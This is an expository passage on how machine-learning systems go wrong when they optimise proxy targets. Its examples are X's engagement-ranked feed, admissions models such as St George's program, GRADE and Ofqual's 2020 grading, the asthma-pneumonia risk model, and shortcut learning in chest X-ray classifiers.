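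The average correlation with amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A preregistered replication, with methods fixed in advance, again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The replication therefore supported the difference between the parties, but not the claim that X's feed runs against the values of both.

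Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. When people marked posts as favourites or reposted them, those posts tended to fit their values, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41 across the two parties. For replies the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up just 6.8% of recorded reactions, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. As a rough illustration, take 100 reactions, seven of them replies, and count each reply as 27 points and everything else as one. The replies then supply 189 of the 282 points, about two-thirds. (X's real formula uses predicted reactions and more than two weights.)

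If Democrats more often reply to posts that offend their values, the algorithm would learn to show them more such posts, and they would reply again. The study didn't test this feedback loop causally. The evidence on replies is also limited, because the analysis of people's own reactions covered 961 reactions from 149 participants, and only about 65 of those (6.8%) were replies. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes beyond the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since favourites and reposts showed the opposite pattern.

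Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has supported the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more "ragebait". He said that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the study describes an older version of the feed, and changing the weights within an engagement target can remove much of the problem. However, 404 Media's report includes no data to check his figure against.

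### The case for engagement

Like other proxies, engagement data is plentiful and easy to collect, whereas surveys produce very little data. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) note in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* that nobody can ask users about every post they see, that answering is tiring, and that an answer about one post may not apply to others.

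Engagement ranking also seems to help keep people on a platform. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the experiment. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 82.1% of those moved to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who kept the chronological feed. People can leave X, so their staying is some evidence that the feed offers them something.

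This evidence is weaker than it looks. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one reduced the corresponding share only from 80.5% to 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Staying is also weak evidence of which posts a person values. A user might visit for news about her friends and put up with the political quarrels. And the target omits effects that users never requested. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved people's policy priorities 0.11 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had discovered through it.

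A more fundamental defence is that actions reveal what people want better than their answers do. Economists have traditionally favoured these *revealed preferences*, partly because people may tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who asks for serious news and then reads gossip may simply enjoy gossip. To allow for this possibility, Kim and colleagues asked their participants to design a feed for an imaginary person, so that they would feel less pressure to present themselves well.

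The researchers interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants blamed the algorithm for putting engagement ahead of quality, an explanation that also excuses their own clicks. The researchers deliberately excluded the four survey respondents whose answers matched their behaviour, so the interviews show how people explain the gap between what they say they want and what they click on, but not how common it is.

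The defence works better for gossip than for angry political posts. Someone who reads gossip to the end has at least chosen to spend time on it. Replying to a post to condemn it may show that a person wanted to condemn it, but it does not show that they want ten more like it the next day. A platform that treats both actions as requests for similar content has to assume that attention always means approval.

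### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each person's roughly 20 tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement feed, this one had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile posts.

Most of the political improvement came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own party. Attacks *by* the reader's party on its opponents remained about as common. A feed built on stated preferences might therefore be calmer mainly because it shows readers less that they disagree with. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They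 suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately and not just by reflex.

The simulation could only rearrange about 20 tweets, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. Civil posts from political opponents may have been too rare in that pool to rise to the top. A platform would have far more posts to choose from, and the study did not test whether the result would be the same.

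A recommender system can ask users about their general values instead of asking about every post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model labels the values in each post and users set how much each value counts. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feeds ranked by engagement and ranked by their chosen values. They could tell the two apart without being told which was which, but found this harder as they combined more values.

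The value order had almost nothing in common with the engagement order. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06. If no posts tie, the two rankings agree on which of two posts should come first in only about 53 cases in 100, and chance alone would give 50. Moving from one target to the other would therefore change the feed almost completely. But a person can recognise her values in a feed without being glad to use it every day, and those values may explain little about why she opens X. Someone who values caring most may still go there for football scores. Epstein told 404 Media that he worries about "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that agree with them.

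Platforms can use both signals. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies already predict survey answers and use them in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Companies that depend on advertising may still hesitate if giving stated preferences more weight reduces time on the site. A separate experiment that moved hostile political posts down Twitter feeds found no drop in likes and shares, which suggests the commercial cost could be small, at least for that change.

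Milli and colleagues also tried a modest version of such a mixture. Many tweets had the same stated-preference score, and the original simulation had ordered them at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side. The researchers chose this rule without users having asked for it, and a platform that adopted it would have to decide for its users that hostility counts against a post.

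## Admissions models that repeat past decisions

In university admissions, the label a model learns to predict is usually a decision other people made about the applicant, such as whether to interview her. A model that predicts these labels perfectly reproduces those decisions, but its accuracy is no evidence that they were good ones.

A university could instead train its model on a later outcome, such as first-year grades or graduation. But those records take years to collect, and they exist only for admitted applicants, a problem called selective labels. Past decisions are a tempting target because they exist for every applicant.

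The people who build these systems often hope to make selection more consistent, and imitation can do that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel scores applicants out of 100. It marks one group 3 points too low on average, and each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 4, depending on who reads the file and when. For that group, the average squared error is

$$3^2 + 4^2 = 25$$

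A model that learns the panel's average score removes the random part and leaves 9, so by this measure it is better than the panel.

When admission depends on a cutoff, scoring applicants more consistently than the panel did can make things worse for a group the panel marks down. Suppose two applicants both deserve to pass by 1 point, but the panel marks one of them down by 3 points because of her group, so her average score is 2 points below the cutoff. The panel's scores vary randomly, so she still passes about 31% of the time, compared with 60% for the other applicant. The model gives each of them their average panel score every time, so it always rejects her and always passes him.

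### A program written to match a panel

Geoffrey Franglen, who wrote the program at St George's, wanted consistency as well as speed. He was the school's vice-dean and one of its assessors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. The first sift eliminated about three-quarters of applicants, while about 70% of those interviewed received an offer.

The program used no learning algorithm, although people often describe it as an early case of biased machine learning. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to match those choices, and revised the rules by hand until the program's scores closely followed the panel's. In 1979 both the program and the assessors graded the applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection, according to Lowry and Macpherson's editorial in the AI Incident Database.

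The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average. An algorithm trained on the same records would probably have learned similar penalties without anybody deciding to include them. Those penalties would also have been harder to find, because they might have been spread over many small weights.

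Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found the penalties by chance. Collier (2020) recalls passing an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked him to change the sex and ethnicity on one of them. Lower scores were better, and the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would get an interview, but 37 as a woman who was not white, which would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties IEEE Spectrum gives, although it describes them as points taken off. This match lends some support to a memory written down 34 years later.

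Other people at the school had known for years. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. When an internal review questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make little difference. The rules did come from that data, but this was no defence, because the earlier admissions were the decisions in question.

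Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. A minister told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had rejected.

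Yet St George's admitted a higher proportion of ethnic-minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. This doesn't show that the program was fair, because we would also need to know the share of applicants with such names. If, hypothetically, 30% of applicants had them, 12% would be low. Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison worrying because it raised the question of what was happening at the other schools. A panel without a program could mark applicants down just as heavily and leave no numerical rule for an inspector to read.

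The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minority applicants required identifying them, but without that information nobody could compare their chances with other applicants'.

### GRADE: learning what a committee would do

By the early 2010s, PhD applications to the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin had almost tripled since the early 1990s, and reading every file at least twice would have taken about 700 hours. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a machine learning system the department used to predict how likely its admissions committee was to admit each applicant. Waters and Miikkulainen trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labelled with the committee's decision, and then applied it to the 588 applicants for 2013.

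GRADE used logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{admit} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^{\top}x}}$$

Here *x* is a list of 427 numbers describing the applicant and *w* is the list of weights. Training minimised the prediction loss plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushed all but 58 of them to exactly zero. Another method predicted almost as well, but Waters and Miikkulainen preferred this one partly because a person could read its weights and check that they were reasonable.

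Some of those weights are unsurprising. Good undergraduate grades and high scores in the quantitative section of the entrance test counted in an applicant's favour. So did words such as "best" and "research" in letters of recommendation, while "good" and "programming" counted against the applicant.

Another weight counted against people who wanted to study machine learning, artificial intelligence or robotics, although they were no weaker than other applicants. The department received many well-qualified applications in those fields, and the number it admitted depended on how many students the fields' professors had asked for. The label "admitted" therefore reflected the competition for places as well as the committee's opinion of the applicant. If the department later hired more machine learning professors, the penalty would be out of date.

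One of the heaviest weights was on the applicant's last university. With 714 institutions in the records, many had sent only a few applicants, so GRADE combined each one's admission record with a starting guess. Its estimate of the share admitted was

$$\frac{\alpha + n^{+}}{\alpha + n^{+} + \beta + n^{-}}$$

where *n*<sup>+</sup> and *n*<sup>−</sup> are the numbers of past applicants from that institution whom the committee admitted and rejected, and *α* and *β* set the starting guess. (The model used the corresponding log odds, a rescaled version of this share.) Let *α* be 1 and *β* be 9, so that an unknown college starts at 10%. A college with six admissions from ten applicants rises to 35%, and one with none from ten falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, but the effect is real: an excellent applicant from the second college starts at a disadvantage because of ten other people.

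GRADE had no information about publications, fellowships, awards, who had written the letters or the applicant's undergraduate subject, because its makers had no reliable way to extract these from the files. They told reviewers to look for this information themselves. They also left out the statement of purpose, in which applicants describe their background and interests, because it did not improve predictions of the committee's decisions. The statement could still contain a good reason to admit someone if past committees had seldom acted on such reasons, or if the software, which reduced documents to word counts, could not detect them. Yasmeen Musthafa, a physics student who criticised the system, told Inside Higher Ed that departments ask for letters and statements precisely to give a hearing to people with weaker grades or from marginalised groups.

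### How good was the imitation?

In 2012 the reviewers did not see GRADE's scores. If the first reviewer favoured rejection and GRADE predicted it, nobody read the file again. In 2013 the scores were visible, and GRADE sorted the 588 applicants into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Only the possible admissions needed a full review. For the others, a reviewer could just check GRADE's score, which took roughly 4 minutes instead of 20. Full reviews fell from 2.06 per applicant in 2011 to 0.62 in 2013. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the committee spent 145 hours on reviews, instead of the 549 the old process would have needed.

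The committee admitted 92 people that year and rejected 496. GRADE predicted 87.1% of these decisions correctly, but a program that rejected everyone would have scored 84.4%, only 16 fewer correct predictions. Waters and Miikkulainen point this out, and say GRADE was much better at the extremes. It could pick out about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections.

A "false rejection" here means a disagreement with the committee, and in 2013 the committee could see GRADE's scores. If GRADE underrated an able applicant and a reviewer agreed after four minutes with her file, the evaluation would count GRADE's score as correct. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, argued that a low score would inevitably affect how a reader saw the file. The 2012 season would have been a cleaner test, but the paper gives detailed accuracy results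 only for 2013.

Reviewers sometimes overruled the system. The largest disagreements were over applicants whom GRADE scored between 1 and 2 out of 5 and reviewers scored between 2 and 4. Waters and Miikkulainen suggest that some of these applicants may have had publications that were not among GRADE's inputs.

Their main evidence against bias was a separate experiment in which they gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. The model put zero weight on all three. They concluded that the committee had decided on academic merit. In The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), Miikkulainen repeated the argument, adding that few techniques for measuring bias existed in 2013.

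However, a zero weight shows only that these attributes added too little to the prediction, once the model had everything else, to justify the penalty for another nonzero weight. An even-handed committee's decisions would produce that result, but a biased committee's might too, if the applicant's college and the wording of her letters already carried most of the information. Critics pointed to women's colleges and historically Black universities, whose past admission rates GRADE would have turned into a score. Manish Raghavan, who studied algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared scores across demographic groups.

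On 1 December 2020, while Waters and Miikkulainen were giving a talk about GRADE, their department announced on Twitter that it no longer used the system, citing the potential for such systems to encode bias. The university later told The Register that the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because changes in data and software had made it hard to maintain. Nobody appears to have published the comparison needed to determine whether GRADE treated any group unfairly.

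### Removing an attribute leaves its proxies

A bias can survive after the attribute behind it is removed from the data. In an invented example, two groups of 100 applicants are equally able, but in the past the panel interviewed 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. The school deletes the column that records the group but keeps a birthplace flag, which marks 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. Within each group, the panel interviewed applicants with and without the flag at the same rate.

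| | First group | Second group | Interviewed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 10 people | 90 people | 5 + 27 = 32 of 100 |
| No flag | 90 people | 10 people | 45 + 3 = 48 of 100 |

A model that sees only the flag learns to give a 32% chance to people who have it and 48% to people who don't. The average chance in each group is then

$$0.9 \times 48\% + 0.1 \times 32\% = 46.4\%$$

$$0.1 \times 48\% + 0.9 \times 32\% = 33.6\%$$

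Deleting the column reduces the gap from 20 points to 12.8, so almost two-thirds of it remains. Whenever a single yes-or-no flag is the only input and the panel's decisions depended only on the group, the remaining gap is the old gap multiplied by the square of the correlation between flag and group. Here the correlation is 0.8, and 0.8² × 20 = 12.8.

Real applications contain many such clues. If a second flag, perhaps for the type of surname, marks the same shares of each group independently of the first, the gap grows back to 15.6 points. With enough weak proxies, a model can recover nearly all of the attribute that the school deleted.

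The result is much worse if the school ranks people by their scores. Suppose it has 80 interviews to give, as many as before. Everyone without the flag scores 48% and everyone with it scores 32%, so all 80 interviews go to people without the flag. If the school picks among them at random, it will interview about 72 people from the first group and eight from the second. The two groups' interview rates change from 50% and 30% under the panel to about 72% and 8%, even though the model's estimates were accurate and it was not given anyone's group.

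Also deleting the birthplace flag would help in this example, but in practice it is hard to know which other fields to delete. Grades, schools and interests all differ somewhat between groups, and a model needs some information to tell applicants apart. Using a label that did not record the panel's preference would remove the reason for the model to treat these fields as clues to an applicant's group.

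Deleting attributes can also make the problem harder to detect. Syracuse University has introduced AI for the first review of applicants' transcripts. Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions* reports that the university tested the process on old applications with personal information removed. This protects applicants' privacy, but if Syracuse also removed race and sex and kept no separate record of them, the test could not have compared the AI's results across those groups.

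### England's A-level grades in 2020

A pupil can also lose out because of other people's results, with no panel involved. English universities make most of their offers conditional on A-levels, exams pupils take at about 18. In 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to produce grades without them.

Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved in each subject. They also ranked their school's pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, and for most classes it used only the ranking.

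It then looked up the grades that the school's pupils had received in the same subject from 2017 to 2019, and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams. When earlier results were available for every pupil, the share of the class that would get a particular grade was

$$P = C + (q - p)$$

*C* is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade. *q* and *p* are the shares of this year's pupils and past pupils, respectively, who would be expected to get it, based on their earlier exam results and national data. Ofqual gave out the resulting grades from the top-ranked pupil down. It also adjusted the grade boundaries to keep national results close to those of previous years.

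Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils this year. Of its 60 chemistry pupils in the previous three years, none got the top grade, A\*, and three got an A. If this year's pupils have similar earlier results, *q* and *p* are equal, so the class gets one A and no A\*. The pupil ranked first gets the A, even if she is the best young chemist in the country. The pupil ranked second gets a B at most, even if he is nearly as good.

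A pupil's own earlier results could hardly help her, because the formula averaged them with those of 19 classmates. If the whole class was stronger than usual, and the expected share of A\* grades rose from 2% to 4%, the school would gain 0.4 of an A\* across its 20 pupils.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor basis for predicting grades. It used the teachers' grades in classes of about five pupils or fewer, and gave those grades some weight in classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sensible, but small classes are more common in private schools, so their pupils kept more of their teachers' generous grades.

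The able chemist's grade can be seen as a failure of specification or of generalisation, depending on what one takes the target to be. If Ofqual's target was to keep each school's results in line with its past, the method achieved this and the target was wrong for her. If the target was the grade she would have got in the exam, the correct prediction was A\*, and the method failed because a pattern in her school's earlier results did not hold for her. Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 results, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks. The test therefore could not show how well the method would work with teachers' rankings.

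Nearly 40% of the grades published on 13 August 2020 were lower than the teachers' grades. Four days later, after protests, the government announced that pupils could have the teacher's grade if it was higher. The share of entries graded A or A\* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Ofqual had been right to expect teachers to grade generously, and pupils with cautious teachers had no remedy. But its method had kept national results steady by limiting the grades individual pupils could get.

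### What agreement with human readers shows

Essay-scoring software imitates a smaller decision, the mark a reader gives an essay. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had used one such program, Project Essay Grade, since 2019. The university's student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel (2025), cites a paper by Corey Palermo of Measurement Incorporated, the company that makes the program. Palermo explains that the program matches features of an essay with the marks human graders gave, and compares this to how Amazon uses page views and purchases to recommend products. According to another article in the newspaper, the admissions office wanted to give staff more time to read essays for content and hoped that scoring would become more consistent.

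Virginia Tech introduced its own essay reader for the 2025–26 admissions cycle, after a record 57,622 first-year applications the year before. Each applicant submits four short essays, which two people used to score and which one person and a language model now score. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. A person takes about two minutes per essay, while the model can scan about 250,000 in under an hour. The university expected to save at least 8,000 hours, roughly the time a second person would need to read every essay.

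Under the old system, a third person read the essay if the first two scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) explains that a second person now reads the essay if the first person's score and the model's differ by more than two points. People make all the final admissions decisions.

The tighter limit should catch more accidental errors. As an invented example, suppose each reader's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two readers would then differ by more than four points on about 6% of essays, and by more than two points on about 35%. If a tired reader gives a good essay a very low mark, the new system is more likely to flag it.

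It cannot notice an error that both readers share. Let *T* be the mark an essay deserves, and *b* an error that human readers typically make with essays of that kind. They might, for instance, give too little credit to plain prose from someone writing in a second language. A model trained to match their marks tends to learn *b* as well. The two scores are

$$H = T + b + e_H \qquad M = T + b + e_M$$

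where *e<sub>H</sub>* and *e<sub>M</sub>* are the separate random errors of the human and the model. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$H - M = e_H - e_M$$

An error that both scores share does not show up in the difference between them. If readers typically take three points off a certain kind of essay, both scores can be three points too low and still agree exactly.

Virginia Tech's old system had the same weakness, because two human readers can also share a prejudice. But its 200 or so readers presumably don't all have the same prejudices, so a second reader would sometimes have disagreed with the first. A model that has learned the readers' average judgement provides less of this variety.

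Agreement can also be high overall but lower for some writers. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared language models with an older type of scoring program. Both differed from human markers on essays by English learners, with larger gaps overall for the older program and subtler ones for the language models.

A good result with one set of essays also doesn't guarantee a good result with another. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites a language model that came within half a point of the human mark on 90.56% of 360 held-back essays. It also says that researchers have barely studied accuracy on new topics or for writers with different first languages. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found little agreement between human markers and five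 language models, all since superseded, on 67 Italian psychology essays. The models' marks also varied a good deal when they scored the same essays again. According to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026), agreement depends on the prompt and the institution as well as on the model. Figures from other systems are therefore weak evidence of how closely Virginia Tech's system matches human markers.

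Virginia Tech says its researchers validated the model and rigorously tested it for accuracy and fairness, but its announcement gives no figures. The university does not appear to have published an evaluation or any results from the first year of use. Applicants can't tell how often the model's assessments differ from those of human readers, or whether they differ more often for some groups than for others.

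Applicants have started using language models to write their essays. CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026) reports that the University of North Carolina stopped scoring essays automatically because widespread AI help with writing had made the ratings less useful. Duke University had already stopped giving essays numerical scores, and its dean of admissions told The Duke Chronicle (2024) that the reasons were generative AI and admissions consultants. If polished prose once helped to identify strong applicants, a program trained on old marks may keep giving it high marks after anyone can produce it. Human readers may make the same mistake, in which case the program's scores would continue to agree with theirs.

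Better evidence comes from a study of a different system, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, co-authored by Louis Hickman, who leads Virginia Tech's research team. Research assistants and admissions officers looked for seven personal qualities in 3,131 applicants' essays about their activities and jobs. One was intrinsic motivation, for which the University of Colorado Boulder gives the example of an applicant who wrote that running track was much more than a sport to her. The researchers trained language models on the human ratings, and the models reproduced them across demographic groups.

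They then compared the models' scores with six-year college graduation, an outcome the raters had not decided. In a national sample of 309,594 applicants, the scores improved predictions of who would graduate. Graduation is also an imperfect proxy, since it depends partly on money and family circumstances, but a model cannot predict it just by copying its raters' mistakes. The first students whose essays Virginia Tech's reader scored were due to start in autumn 2026, so the university could compare the scores with first-year grades in 2027 and with six-year graduation in 2032.

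## Missing context and misleading patterns

The admissions models went wrong mostly because their labels recorded people's opinions. A model can also mislead when its labels are plain facts, such as whether a patient died. The pattern it learns may be real and hold up in every test on held-back records, yet still lead to bad decisions. Sometimes the model's inputs leave out something that shaped the outcomes. In other cases, several patterns fit the records equally well, and the model learns one that later fails.

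### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed to be admitted to hospital. Each model predicted a patient's chance of dying. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for them, safer.

One program in the project learned rules that people could read. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for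 Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk about the project, adds that these patients probably notice breathing trouble early and reach a doctor sooner.

A hospital that acted on the prediction would have sent asthma patients home as low-risk cases, taking away the treatment that had made their risk low.

The recorded death rate is an average over the kinds of care *c* that patients received:

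$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{asthma})\; P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of asthma patients get intensive care and 5% of them die, while the other 10% get ordinary care and 30% of them die. Their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If 11% of other patients die, the model is right that asthma patients die less often. But the hospital wants to know what would happen if it sent asthma patients home, and probably 30% or more of them would die.

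More records of the same kind would only make the 7.5% figure more precise. Recording each patient's care would be of limited help, because few asthma patients went without intensive care, and those few may have been unusual. An experiment that assigned care at random would give a clear answer, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical.

The shop that doesn't know about a television bought elsewhere is also missing context, as was GRADE when it scored applicants without data on their publications. The missing information made those predictions less accurate, but here the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, so a test on held-back patients would have confirmed it. If the target is death under usual care, this is a specification failure, because even a model that predicted every such death would send home people whom only intensive care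 had saved.

### How a readable model exposed the rule

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.) The researchers still rejected the networks as too risky and chose logistic regression.

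Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which a person could change to zero or make positive. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too, and they knew ways to fix it, such as retraining a network without asthma patients. But they worried that they couldn't look inside the networks for similar patterns. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

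Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that people can read. It adds up separate risk scores for each input and for ten pairs of inputs, and a person can view each of these as a graph. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy for these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, whose models are hard to read.

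The asthma graph again showed lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care, but they recommend investigating before changing the model. A doctor can delete the asthma graph, or redraw it to show higher risk, without altering the others. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because wheezing and chronic lung disease would remain as inputs and could partly stand in for it, as the birthplace flag did in the admissions example.

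This kind of inspection works only if someone can recognise a wrong pattern. A doctor can see at once that asthma should not make pneumonia safer. But the same model showed a small jump in risk at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether it arose because doctors treat people over 85 differently or was an accident of the data.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not the reason the label is right. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition. It finds that existing accounts agree that a shortcut is easy to learn and is enough for good scores on standard tests, but not for doing the task in general.

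In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from Indiana. These differences partly reflect how the reports were converted into labels, as well as how ill the patients were.

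A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. Its AUC fell to 0.815 on images from Indiana, which supplied none of the training data. It was also much lower when each training hospital was tested alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The hospitals' different pneumonia rates explain this odd result. Most of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and most of the others from the NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image usually ranks an image with pneumonia above one without it. Zech and colleagues found that this rule, which ignores the patient's lungs, has an AUC of 0.861. The rule is useless within a single hospital because it gives every image there the same score.

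A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But removing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell the emergency department's X-rays from those of the wards every time. The researchers discovered only after looking through the images that the two used different makes of scanner.

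To test whether the network would use such clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets that all had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed mainly in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
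| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's source predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the hospitals that supplied its training images. Its performance at Indiana did not improve, and apparently got somewhat worse. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but for all four unequal training sets, the gap between the scores at Indiana and at the training hospitals was unlikely to be due to chance.

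### Why training favours easy features

At each small step of training, a feature that is large or prominent in the input has more effect on the loss, so the model comes to depend on it sooner. A simple linear model shows how this works. Its output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, where *x*<sub>1</sub> measures a scanner mark and *x*<sub>2</sub> measures signs of disease. At each step, weight *j* changes in proportion to

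$$\sum_i r_i\, x_{ij}$$

where *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the value of feature *j* in example *i*, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is how quickly the loss falls as the output for that example rises.

In this invented case, both features always match the diagnosis in the training data, but the mark is three times as strong, with values of 3 or −3 where the sign of disease is 1 or −1. If both weights start at zero, *w*<sub>1</sub> is always three times *w*<sub>2</sub>. The mark therefore contributes 3 × 3 = 9 units to the output for every unit from the sign of disease. At a new hospital where a sick patient's image has the opposite mark, the output is −9 + 1 = −8, and the model confidently classifies her as healthy. Training did not correct this weighting because no training image had a mark and a sign of disease that indicated different diagnoses.

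Real networks can favour an easy feature even when it is less reliable. In experiments with photographs of birds, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) kept the predictive value of the bird fixed at 0.99 and varied that of the background. As the background became more predictive, the network made more mistakes on birds in front of the "wrong" background, and it was far more sensitive to this change than the best possible classifier would have been. The researchers concluded that the background was more *available*, meaning easier for the network to pick up. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) similarly reports that in real datasets, the labels networks had in effect learned were more available than the true ones. It also tested an artificial shortcut, a patch added to images of handwritten digits, and found that a larger patch was more available.

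### Underspecification

People usually choose between two models by comparing their test scores. If many different models have the same score, the scores don't show which one has learned the intended pattern. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

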